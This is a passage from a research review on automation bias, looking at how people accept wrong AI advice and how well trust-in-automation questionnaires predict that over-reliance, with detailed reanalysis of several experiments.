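Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied errors the AI made on its own, not ones planted by researchers. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each, showed them an AI's answer with citations, and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. In 15 of those 17, the physician had judged that at least one cited source supported the AI's answer. Citations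 that seem to support a wrong answer can apparently mislead even people who check them, though the physicians made these judgments themselves and the experiment did not vary them.

### How the effect varies with task and interface

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Its examples include medical diagnosis and writing. In the writing example, one chatbot's suggestions changed both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

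*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Some participants used an interface that only required them to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the correct ones. Requiring corrections made people more likely to let wrong suggestions stand. Participants with more favourable attitudes towards AI also caught fewer errors.

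Showing people advice they didn't ask for seems to make less difference. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants declined 2% of questions when they had to request the AI's answer and 1% when it appeared automatically, although the two figures come from different experiments.

Evidence is mixed on whether incentives reduce reliance on AI. Paying people for accuracy reduced their reliance in the film experiments, but Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a performance bonus. One possible reason for the difference is that the film experiments also charged people for wrong answers and let them avoid the charge by declining to answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task, and that research has not settled whether inexperience, workload or trust in the system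 consistently contribute to the bias.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Planted errors let researchers control who sees a mistake and on which question, so they can attribute a difference between groups to the AI's output. The resulting follow rate on wrong output (F) measures what happens when the AI errs, not how often it errs. The harm to users depends on both:

share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted = AI error rate × F

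If people accept 80% of wrong outputs, they will accept 40 wrong outputs in every 100 from an AI that errs half the time, but fewer than two from an AI that errs 2% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI with a similarly low error rate. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Adopting the wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's accuracy in 12 observations, which is 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all observations.

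The film experiments also don't show how often current chatbots mislead their users. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the other five.

Researchers also cannot safely multiply F from an experiment with many planted errors by a real system's lower error rate, because F may depend on how often the AI errs. People may become suspicious if they meet a mistake every few minutes, and may stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct answers. F also depends on how easy the chosen errors are to spot. The teachers had a checklist, whereas many people asked about Monica's car would have had nothing to compare the answer with.

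Natural errors avoid some of these problems, and people accept many of them too. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), students worked through reasoning problems with live access to ChatGPT and accepted 62% of its incorrect recommendations. But natural errors tend to occur on hard questions, which people may also get wrong by themselves, and a good system makes few errors. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 cases in which a physician was right and the AI was wrong, so their estimate that physicians kept the right answer 65% of the time has a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 78%.

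## How is a person's general trust in automation measured?

Researchers measure general trust by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Most questionnaires use a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and researchers add up or average the answers. They intend the score to measure a trait, a lasting characteristic of the person. Other questionnaires ask people to rate statements such as "I am confident in the system" with one product in mind. Those scores measure system trust, which is a state.

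Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, collected 52 questionnaires on trust in people or technology, with a total of 609 statements. They concluded that many of the statements measured something other than trust, such as how much people enjoy using a system.

### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable to the extent that it is free of random error. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how closely the answers to different statements agree with one another. If all the statements have the same spread of answers, the formula is:

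alpha = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* (Nießen, Beierlein and colleagues, 2021) reports an alpha of 0.67 for three statements about trust in other people, which implies an average correlation of about 0.40. With the same average correlation, six statements would have an alpha of 0.80, and twelve would have 0.89. A long questionnaire can therefore reach a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related, and a short one can do so by repeating the same statement in slightly different words.

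Researchers calculate alpha from a single sitting, so it doesn't measure whether people would answer the same way later. To measure that, they give the questionnaire twice and correlate the two sets of scores. The three statements about trust in people had a retest correlation of 0.78, higher than their alpha. This can happen when people answer the three statements differently from one another but give much the same answers the second time.

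A questionnaire is valid if its score reflects what it is meant to measure. A "trust in AI" questionnaire made up of six statements about enjoying trying new gadgets could have an excellent alpha and retest correlation and still be useless for finding out who believes a chatbot. Researchers check validity by testing whether scores correlate with related measures, stay distinct from measures of other things, and predict behaviour. The last test matters most for over-reliance, and trust questionnaires have the most trouble passing it.

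### Scales of complacency

The oldest of the main questionnaires, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, comes from aviation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) developed it in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"* to identify people likely to stop monitoring an automated system properly. They wrote 100 statements about automation, and four expert readers chose 20, including four fillers that did not count towards the score. Scores can range from 16 to 80, and the 139 students who first took it averaged 58.

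Some statements in the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale are dated, referring to video recorders, library card catalogues and cash machines. One reads, "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Someone could agree with that because of a bad experience at a bank counter rather than because they trust automation. The 1993 paper also included only 12 of the 16 scored statements, and later researchers could not obtain the other four.

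Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.90, but other figures in their paper imply a lower one. The strongest common pattern in the students' answers accounted for 19% of the variation, which limits alpha to about 0.72 for 16 statements with equal spread. When 475 online workers later rated the 12 published statements, alpha was 0.74 overall but below 0.40 for three of the four subscales, including the one labelled "trust", for which Singh and colleagues had reported 0.89.

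Those 475 people were taking part in the development of a revised scale, published in 2019. Its developers wrote ten statements that name no particular technology and mostly describe someone with a lot to do, because people tend to neglect automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The statements formed two groups of five:

- Alleviating workload covers willingness to hand work over, as in "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" (alpha 0.84).
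- Monitoring covers reluctance to keep watch, as in "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" (alpha 0.77).

The two scores had a correlation of only 0.14, so people who are happy to delegate to automation are barely more likely than others to consider checking it a waste of time. This distinction matters for chatbots because a person may use one all day and still check its answers.

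### Scales of general trust

The psychologist Stephanie Merritt's Propensity to Trust Machines scale comes closer to general trust. It has six statements, including the one about trusting machines until there is a reason not to. Among the 475 online workers, it had an alpha of 0.89, and the answers fitted a single underlying trait. Its weakness is that most people score high; the average here was 3.92 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If a researcher split such a sample into "high trust" and "low trust" halves, many people in the low half would still trust machines somewhat.

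Merritt also helped develop a measure of the "perfect automation schema", the belief that automation works flawlessly. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes high expectations ("Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions") from all-or-none thinking ("If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken"). People who score high on all-or-none thinking lose more trust after an error, so they could over-rely on automation at first and under-rely on it later. A plain trust score would not reveal this change.

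The scale has been less dependable than the concept it measures. Among the online workers, alpha was 0.69 for the four usable statements on high expectations and 0.64 for the three on all-or-none thinking. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues have since produced a new version, described in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (2023).

Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire measures trust as both a trait and a state. Most of its 19 statements concern a particular system, but three form a subscale for the general propensity to trust. One is "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", which researchers score in reverse. Agreement with it may reflect ordinary prudence, since someone can be careful with unfamiliar systems and trust familiar ones completely. With only three statements, the subscale can do little to average out such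 ambiguities. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for research on robots, reports that Körber tested reliability and validity but did not run a follow-up test of the questionnaire's structure, and that two statements were added after the analysis.

Scholz and colleagues built the most thoroughly tested of these trait measures, the PTT-A (propensity to trust in automated technology). It comes in versions of 14 and six statements, and covers four aspects of trust:

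- competence, or whether automated systems are able to do their job
- benevolence, or whether they work in people's interest
- integrity, or whether they follow acceptable principles
- trusting stance, or a person's readiness to choose trust when the outcome is uncertain

Benevolence and integrity are odd qualities to attribute to a machine, and participants judged about a third of the statements about them impossible to answer properly. But their answers to those statements followed much the same pattern as their answers to the others, so Scholz and colleagues kept both aspects in the scale.

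### Scales of trust in one system, and of liking AI

One of the field's most widely used trust questionnaires was published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000. Its 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive", are about whichever system the person is rating, so it measures system trust. Researchers sometimes shorten it and replace "the system" with "AI" to get a quick measure of general trust, but the evidence gathered for the original wording doesn't carry over to the new one. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) supports using the original scale for a range of AI applications, but the scale still measures trust in those particular systems rather than general trust.

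The scale may also measure more than one thing. Its creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, but a later analysis found two related factors. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the scale with 1,485 people and likewise concluded that trust and distrust can coexist. For example, a user might find a chatbot dependable on grammar but still suspect its maker's motives. A single total score would place that user in the middle, alongside someone with no opinion.

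Attitude questionnaires measure something broader than trust. On the ATTARI-12, described in TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI*, people rate 12 statements, including "I look forward to future AI developments" and "I am afraid of AI". The General Attitudes towards AI Scale, also commonly used, scores positive and negative attitudes separately. Liking AI is different from trusting it. An illustrator may be sure that image generators work well and resent them for that reason. An enthusiast may love chatbots but check everything they produce. A study finding that people with positive attitudes accept more AI errors therefore does not by itself show that trust is the cause.

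### Is general trust a single, stable trait?

The PTT-A provides the best evidence that general trust is a single trait. In a British sample of 669 people, those who rated automated systems as competent also tended to rate them high on the scale's other three aspects, and one general factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variance the answers shared. Scholz and colleagues advise against interpreting the four aspects separately.

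Neighbouring scales are not interchangeable with it, however. The developers of the revised complacency scale gave several questionnaires to the same 475 people and asked how often they would monitor automation in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. The results allow a direct comparison:

| Scale | Statements | Correlation with propensity to trust machines | Correlation with intended monitoring |
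|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to Trust Machines | 6 | – | −0.15 |
| Complacency-Potential Rating Scale | 12 | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating workload | 5 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| High expectations | 4 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| All-or-none thinking | 3 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Despite its name, the original complacency scale is far more closely related to general trust than to intended monitoring. General trust only weakly predicts whether people say they would monitor the automation. The monitoring scale predicts this best, but partly because it is the most similar to the outcome. People who call monitoring a waste of time will naturally say they would do little of it, and neither answer shows what they would do in the car.

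General trust in automation is related to trust in people but distinct from it. Scholz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between the two after allowing for measurement error, which means they share about a fifth of their variation. People with a greater affinity for technology also trusted technology more, but this affinity was unrelated to their trust in people. When participants watched short videos of two robots, the PTT-A predicted how trustworthy they found the robots and whether they would want to use them. Across these and other outcomes, it explained between 1% and 8% of variation beyond what affinity for technology explained, so general trust differs from that affinity, though sometimes only slightly.

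Singh and colleagues measured students' complacency twice, three months apart, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of scores. Only 44 of the original 139 students returned the second questionnaire, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.77 to 0.93. People who return questionnaires may also be more consistent than those who don't. Scholz and colleagues repeated the PTT-A after about a year and found scores roughly as stable as those for agreeableness, a standard personality trait.

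These correlations show that people largely kept their rank, but not whether the whole population shifted. If everyone became one point more trusting, the retest correlation would still be perfect. Scholz and colleagues also finished collecting data in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched, so their results don't show whether people's rankings held steady while hundreds of millions of them were getting used to chatbots.

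### Why the wording matters

Scores from scales that ask about "machines", "automation" or "AI" are not directly comparable, because each word may bring different things to mind. "Machines" may suggest lifts and dishwashers, which nearly always work. "Automation" may suggest an autopilot or a factory, and "AI" a chatbot, a self-driving car or a film villain. Someone can sensibly trust "machines" more than "AI" if these are the examples they have in mind.

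The revised complacency scale does not name specific devices, so that its statements will not become outdated and people can think of technologies they know. But two people with the same score may have been thinking about different things. A narrower scale, such as one about chatbots, would avoid this and might better predict chatbot use, but Scholz and colleagues point out that it would be harder to interpret outside its own field. Gnambs (2025) describes a similar range among attitude scales, from those about AI as a whole to those about single technologies.

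Researchers should choose the level of generality that suits their question. To test whether general trust affects how people treat a chatbot's errors, they need statements that aren't about that chatbot but are specific enough that people don't think of unrelated machines such as dishwashers. Statements about "AI systems" are probably the closest fit for now, although the PTT-A's validation used robots, not chatbots.

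Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, so they will appear trusting if every statement favours automation. The same habit could lead them to accept an AI's suggestions, which would create a correlation between measured trust and over-reliance that has nothing to do with trust in automation. The usual safeguard is to include negative statements, as the PTT-A does. But these can work poorly, and researchers dropped them from the perfect automation schema measure for that reason.

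### The timing problem

Skitka, like Vicente and Matute, asked participants about their trust only after the task, which may already have changed it. Someone who followed the AI throughout the session may infer from that behaviour that they must trust it, while someone who caught it making mistakes may report less trust than they arrived with. Either effect would make trust appear to predict over-reliance even if it had no influence.

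*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) shows that a task can alter trust ratings. Participants reviewed the output of a system that located objects in photographs. Those who had to correct the outlines it drew around objects trusted it less than those who only marked its answers as right or wrong. All groups thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed. In a similar task about the topics of texts, participants thought accuracy improved, but again it had not. The ratings partly reflected the work participants had done, not just the quality of the system or any disposition to trust they already had.

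Even a rating taken during the task has this problem. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, Sharan and Romano (2020) had people guess whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it, and gave them suggestions that were right only by chance. People who followed more suggestions also reported more trust in them, but the trust could have led them to follow the suggestions, or following the suggestions could have raised their trust.

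Recent experience should affect answers to general statements less than answers about the system just used, but it can still affect them. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a poor chatbot will probably think of it first when they read "AI systems". It is safest to measure general trust before the task, preferably on another day, so that the questions don't prompt people to behave consistently with their answers. Scholz and colleagues measured general trust in one session and reactions to the robots in a later one. Researchers who also want to follow changes in trust can add a separate state measure. In *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, Holthausen built one for trust in a particular driving situation and found that it measured something distinct from general trust.

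### Do trust scores predict reliance?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. More trusting people did not necessarily depend on automation more. An earlier synthesis of dozens of studies, *A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation*, examined what shapes trust, so it cannot settle whether trust changes behaviour.

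The figures are much higher when people report their own reliance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice. Trust was strongly linked to people's belief that their trust was well judged (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and that belief was strongly linked to reported reliance (0.60). But each person gave all their answers in one questionnaire, so anyone who felt good about their chosen system would tend to give high ratings throughout. Rehman acknowledges that the survey did not measure whether reliance was appropriate.

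Trust scores may not predict how much people use automation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US military aviators perform several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation they could switch on or off. Aviators with higher general trust also reported higher trust in this automation on Jian, Bisantz and Drury's questionnaire, but neither score predicted how much they used it. The type of task mattered more, as aviators were more likely to hand over demanding tasks such as tracking a target. With 17 people, however, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust.

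General trust probably has only a modest effect on reliance, because it is several steps away from a particular decision. Suppose that general trust correlated at 0.4 with trust in a given chatbot, that trust in the chatbot correlated at 0.3 with reliance, and that general trust affected reliance only through trust in the chatbot. The correlation between general trust and reliance would then be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. An experiment would need about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

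Measurement error shrinks correlations further:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behaviour score)

If the true correlation between trust and behaviour is 0.40, and the reliability is 0.89 for the trust scale and 0.50 for the record of behaviour, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.27 on average. A reliability of 0.50 is plausible when an experiment includes only a handful of AI errors. A better questionnaire would then help little, because most of the noise comes from measuring behaviour. Scholz and colleagues also note that personality traits tend to have small correlations with specific actions. In their study, participants imagined sending part of £10 to a stranger or an unfamiliar robot. The amount would triple on arrival, and the recipient could send some back. People with high general trust in technology sent more,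 but the PTT-A predicted how much they sent to the robot no better than trust in people did.

A low correlation between trust and overall use also does not show whether trust predicts over-reliance. The aviators performed better when they used automation more, so heavy use was often sensible. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings as well as behaviour, so it should be possible to test separately how trust relates to following right advice and following wrong advice.

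How well a trust score predicts behaviour may also depend on whether the AI is always present or people choose to switch it on. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes these two kinds of automation. Dependence on automation that is always present varies with trust, but also with accuracy, task difficulty and experience. A small body of research suggests that the choice to switch automation on depends on trust combined with self-confidence. An AI summary above search results resembles the first kind, and a chatbot that someone has to open resembles the second.

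## Do people who trust AI more accept more of its errors?

In three recent studies, people who viewed AI more favorably did worse when it was wrong. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, people with more trust in AI followed more of a chatbot's wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. When Beck and colleagues had people check AI-suggested figures, those who liked AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed people AI advice about photographs of faces, and those with fewer negative views of AI judged the faces less well.

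These results don't show whether trusting people simply accept more AI output of every kind or are also worse at telling right output from wrong. They also don't show whether trust itself causes people to accept more errors or is only correlated with something else that does.

### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

Shaw and Nave's participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a coat and a scarf cost £110 together and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf, the scarf seems to cost £10 but actually costs £5. In Study 1, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could open a chat window and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Both kinds of answer came with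 a short explanation.

People without the AI chat solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% when the AI had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. Both of these figures include puzzles they did without opening the chat. People with the chat were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), even though about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

After the puzzles, participants rated three statements about trust in AI, taken from Jian, Bisantz and Drury's questionnaire. Each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of opening the chat by 1.64. Once people had opened it, each extra standard deviation multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47. In percentages, this works out roughly as follows:

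| When the AI had the wrong answer | Trust one SD below average | Average trust | Trust one SD above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat | 41% | 53% | 65% |
| Followed the answer after opening the chat | 53% | 80% | 93% |
| Did both | 22% | 42% | 60% |

The middle column shows the averages in Study 1, and the outer columns apply the odds ratios to them. Real differences between groups were probably somewhat smaller, because the odds ratios describe individuals, and averaging over many people narrows the gap. The estimate for following wrong answers is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 6.73). Still, trust seems to matter both for whether people ask for the AI's answer and for whether they follow it when it is wrong. An experiment that showed everyone the answer would have missed the effect on asking.

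In Study 2, all 485 participants could use the chat, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Trust again predicted both whether people opened the chat and whether they followed the AI's answer. Among those who opened it, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 2.5, this time with right and wrong answers combined. The time limit did not clearly change this effect.

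People who used the chat at least twice had an average trust score of 4.44, compared with 3.45 for those who used it once or never. Shaw and Nave overstate the precision of this comparison. Their test has 2,269 degrees of freedom, far more than the number of participants, so they seem to have treated each answer as if it came from a different person. Allowing for seven answers per person would reduce the t statistic from 15 to about 6, and the difference would still be clear.

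### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave found people adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out, a behaviour they call cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They think surrender can be sensible when the system is usually better than the person.

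The researchers looked at every case in which someone opened the chat and the AI was wrong. They counted the case as surrender if the person followed the AI, and as offloading if the person rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. Across all their studies, 73% of cases were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the remaining 7%, the person rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one. Each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of surrender rather than offloading by 4.36.

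These labels are based on what people answered, although the theory is about how they thought. Someone who read the explanation carefully, tried the algebra and made the same mistake as the AI would count as surrendering. So would someone who had already thought of £10 for the scarf and then saw the AI give the same answer. Participants didn't give an answer before seeing the AI's, so nobody can separate such cases from changes of mind. Such cases were probably common, because people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong and the AI's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

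Comparing participants with people who worked alone gives a better idea of the harm. When the AI had the wrong answer, participants with access to it were 14 points less accurate than people without it. They opened the chat on only about half of those puzzles. If they did as well as the group without AI on the rest, their accuracy was about 27 points lower on the puzzles where they opened it.

### More acceptance or poorer judgment?

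Shaw and Nave also pooled the data from these two studies with a third study and a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. People were much more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and the gap was larger among people who trusted AI more. For each extra standard deviation of trust, the odds ratio between the two conditions was 2.81 times as large (95% confidence interval 2.36 to 3.34).

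Trust could produce the whole pooled result in this analysis without making anyone worse at recognising an error. If each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of ending up with the AI's answer by 1.68, whether or not that answer was right, the pooled figure would be 1.68 × 1.68, or about 2.8.

Opening the chat more often also widens the gap in accuracy. In Study 1, participants opened it on about 54% of the puzzles, and the gap was 39.5 points. If they followed the AI's answers at the same rates, someone who opened the chat on 70% of the puzzles would have a gap of about 52 points, and someone who opened it on 35% would have one of about 26. So part of the pooled effect may reflect how often trusting people asked the AI, rather than how they treated its answers.

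An analysis of acceptance would avoid the trap, but the main text of Shaw and Nave's paper gives a separate effect of trust only for following wrong answers. Their overall follow rates do offer a clue, though. Converting them to sensitivity and criterion, with acceptance of the AI's answer as the response, gives these values:

| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
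| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |

In Study 2, people who opened the chat hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Higher trust could not make this much worse, so its strong effect on how often people followed the AI probably came from a greater readiness to accept any answer. In these experiments, AI errors did more harm to people with higher trust because they accepted more answers, including wrong ones. The evidence that trust also makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones is much weaker.

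The trust scores also have the timing problem, because participants gave them after the puzzles. Good solvers could more easily catch the AI's errors and give it lower trust scores, so differences in skill could make higher trust scores go with more wrong answers, even among people who started with the same level of trust.

In Shaw and Nave's data, the correlations between trust and the other measured traits, including fluid intelligence, were all below 0.2 in size. This suggests that puzzle skill did not strongly shape the trust scores, because a strong effect would probably have produced a larger correlation with intelligence.

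People also seem to learn little about an AI's accuracy unless someone tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued either for right answers or for wrong ones. When people got feedback after each conversation, the chatbot arguing for right answers persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one arguing for wrong answers 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so repeated bad advice did not make the chatbot less persuasive. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first two studies received no feedback either, and many may have finished with about as much trust as they started with.

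### Attitudes recorded a week earlier

Beck and colleagues avoided the timing problem. They asked 3,187 adults in the United States to rate six statements about AI and automation, and a week later invited them to a seemingly unrelated job checking emissions figures. The typical participant had completed more than 500 other tasks on the same website, so few are likely to have had the survey in mind. Only 1,230 of those surveyed took the job. The other 1,554 of the 2,784 participants had not answered the survey, so the findings on attitudes come from less than half of the sample.

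Beck and colleagues had each person check ten figures against tables from company reports. They chose the figures themselves but presented them as AI output. The first three were all right or all wrong, depending on the group. They scored only the last seven, of which four were wrong and three right. They measured how often people accepted wrong figures (the follow rate on wrong output, F) and how often people rejected correct ones (1 − H).

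Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures. The more sceptical half was more accurate overall, but it also rejected more correct figures. Favourable attitudes were still associated with more missed errors and lower accuracy after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

In the 2026 journal version, Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The effect may still be small, because the demographic effects were mixed. The 2025 version shows the attitude effects in charts without stating their size in the text. How many errors participants caught also depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as mistyped digits and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting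 rules.

Sceptics who catch more errors and reject more correct figures may simply have a stricter criterion for accepting any figure. Their higher accuracy does not rule this out, because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favours people who reject more. Suppose a sceptic catches ten percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast and also rejects ten points more of the correct figures. With four wrong figures out of seven, the sceptic's accuracy is 1.4 points higher. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, it would be nine points lower.

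The count of false corrections is also coarse, because it is based on only three correct figures per person. Some of these were hard to recognise as correct. Only 21% of participants correctly judged one from a BlackBerry report. Judging it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, so a sceptic who rejected it may have been careful but lacked the expertise.

Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how participants handled the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have held firm beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Alternatively, they suggest that participants may have judged each figure on its own. In that case, beliefs about AI should have mattered less, which is hard to reconcile with the attitude results.

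The survey measured attitudes to AI, not trust alone, so it supports a link between over-reliance and a person's general outlook on AI. Trust is likely one part of that outlook.

The people who had not answered the survey performed much like the half of respondents who were more favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues point out that most checking jobs recruit people without a survey. But the people who had not answered may also have differed from the respondents in ways unrelated to AI, such as their willingness to return for a second task.

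### Judging faces with human or AI advice

Someone who accepts too much from an AI might accept too much from anyone, and a study by Pearson and colleagues can help to test this. They showed 295 people 80 images of faces, half real and half made by AI, and asked which were which. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from other people for one group and from an AI for the other. The researchers had written all the predictions, and exactly half were right.

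The source made little difference. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 of the 80 predictions if they thought an AI had made them and 46.9 if they thought people had. Accuracy was 66%, almost the same as the 67% in an earlier study without advice.

After the faces, participants completed the General Attitudes towards AI Scale. Its positive score (for statements such as "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier") did not predict performance, but its score for negative views did. In the AI group, people with more negative views of AI did better. Pearson and colleagues reversed the negative score, so that a high score means few negative views, and each extra point on this five-point scale went with a d′ that was 0.19 lower (p = 0.008). In the group with human advice, the scale had no statistically significant effect.

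Pearson and colleagues describe d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, and c as a leaning towards answering "real" or "synthetic". The formulas in their method section imply something else. They count a correct judgment as a hit if the advice was right, and an incorrect judgment as a false alarm if the advice was wrong. With only two possible answers, both are cases in which the participant agreed with the advice. On those definitions, d′ measures how well people told right advice from wrong, and a negative c means that they leaned towards accepting it. The average rates of agreement give values close to the published ones:

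| | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | d′ from these rates | Published d′ | c from these rates | Published c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice | 76% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.29 | −0.32 |
| Human advice | 76% | 42% | 0.90 | 0.94 | −0.24 | −0.27 |

The match for d′ is weak evidence, because an accuracy of 66% would give a similar value under either interpretation. The match for c is stronger evidence, as is the finding that people who said they had ignored the advice had a c 0.26 higher than people who said they had always used it. Ignoring advice should make people agree with it less, but there is no obvious reason it should make them call more faces synthetic.

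If this interpretation is right, fewer negative views of AI went with poorer discrimination and had no clear link to acceptance. That differs from both the pattern in the puzzles and the emissions task and what blind following would produce. Suppose someone who can judge 70% of the faces correctly follows the advice blindly on a random share of them. As that share rises from 10% to 30%, d′ falls from 0.94 to 0.78, and c falls further, from −0.14 to −0.42. If people with fewer negative views had followed the advice blindly more often, they should have had a clearly lower c, but Pearson and colleagues found no such effect.

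These people may have had a lower d′ because they were worse at judging faces. The advice came with no reasons, so they could only tell whether it was right by looking at the face. Poor face judgment would therefore lower d′ even in someone who ignored the advice. It should also lower d′ in the group that received human advice, so the study's conclusion depends heavily on the claim that attitudes mattered only with AI advice.

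Pearson and colleagues do not report a test of that claim. They found a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other, but two similar effects can easily produce that pattern. They give no estimate for the human-advice group. The effect was −0.15 in the whole sample and −0.19 in the AI group, so it was roughly −0.11 with human advice if the groups were about equal in size. The difference of 0.08 between the groups is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10. The data are therefore compatible with the same effect in both groups and do not support the conclusion that AI advice is "uniquely placed" to bias people.

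As in the puzzle experiments, participants answered the questionnaire after the task. Catching bad predictions could therefore have made them view AI more negatively. Negative views would then be linked to good performance only in the AI group, which is the pattern Pearson and colleagues describe.

### Other results, including contrary ones

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, linked trust to an earlier step, the decision to check an answer. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could consult other websites, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on the views they already held, including their prior trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some participants always checked and others never did.

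Yazan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people with high trust in automation accepted AI output with less scrutiny, while people with low trust rejected correct output. The pattern was similar in the emissions task, where sceptics accepted less incorrect output but rejected more correct output.

Other studies have found no link, or the opposite one. Vicente and Matute found a clear correlation between trust and copied errors in two experiments but almost none in the third. In Ranes and colleagues' small study of military aviators, general trust did not predict automation use. In Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's 1993 experiment, people with a high potential for complacency noticed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant. Pearson and colleagues cite a face-matching study in which people gained more from an automated aid if they viewed it favourably.

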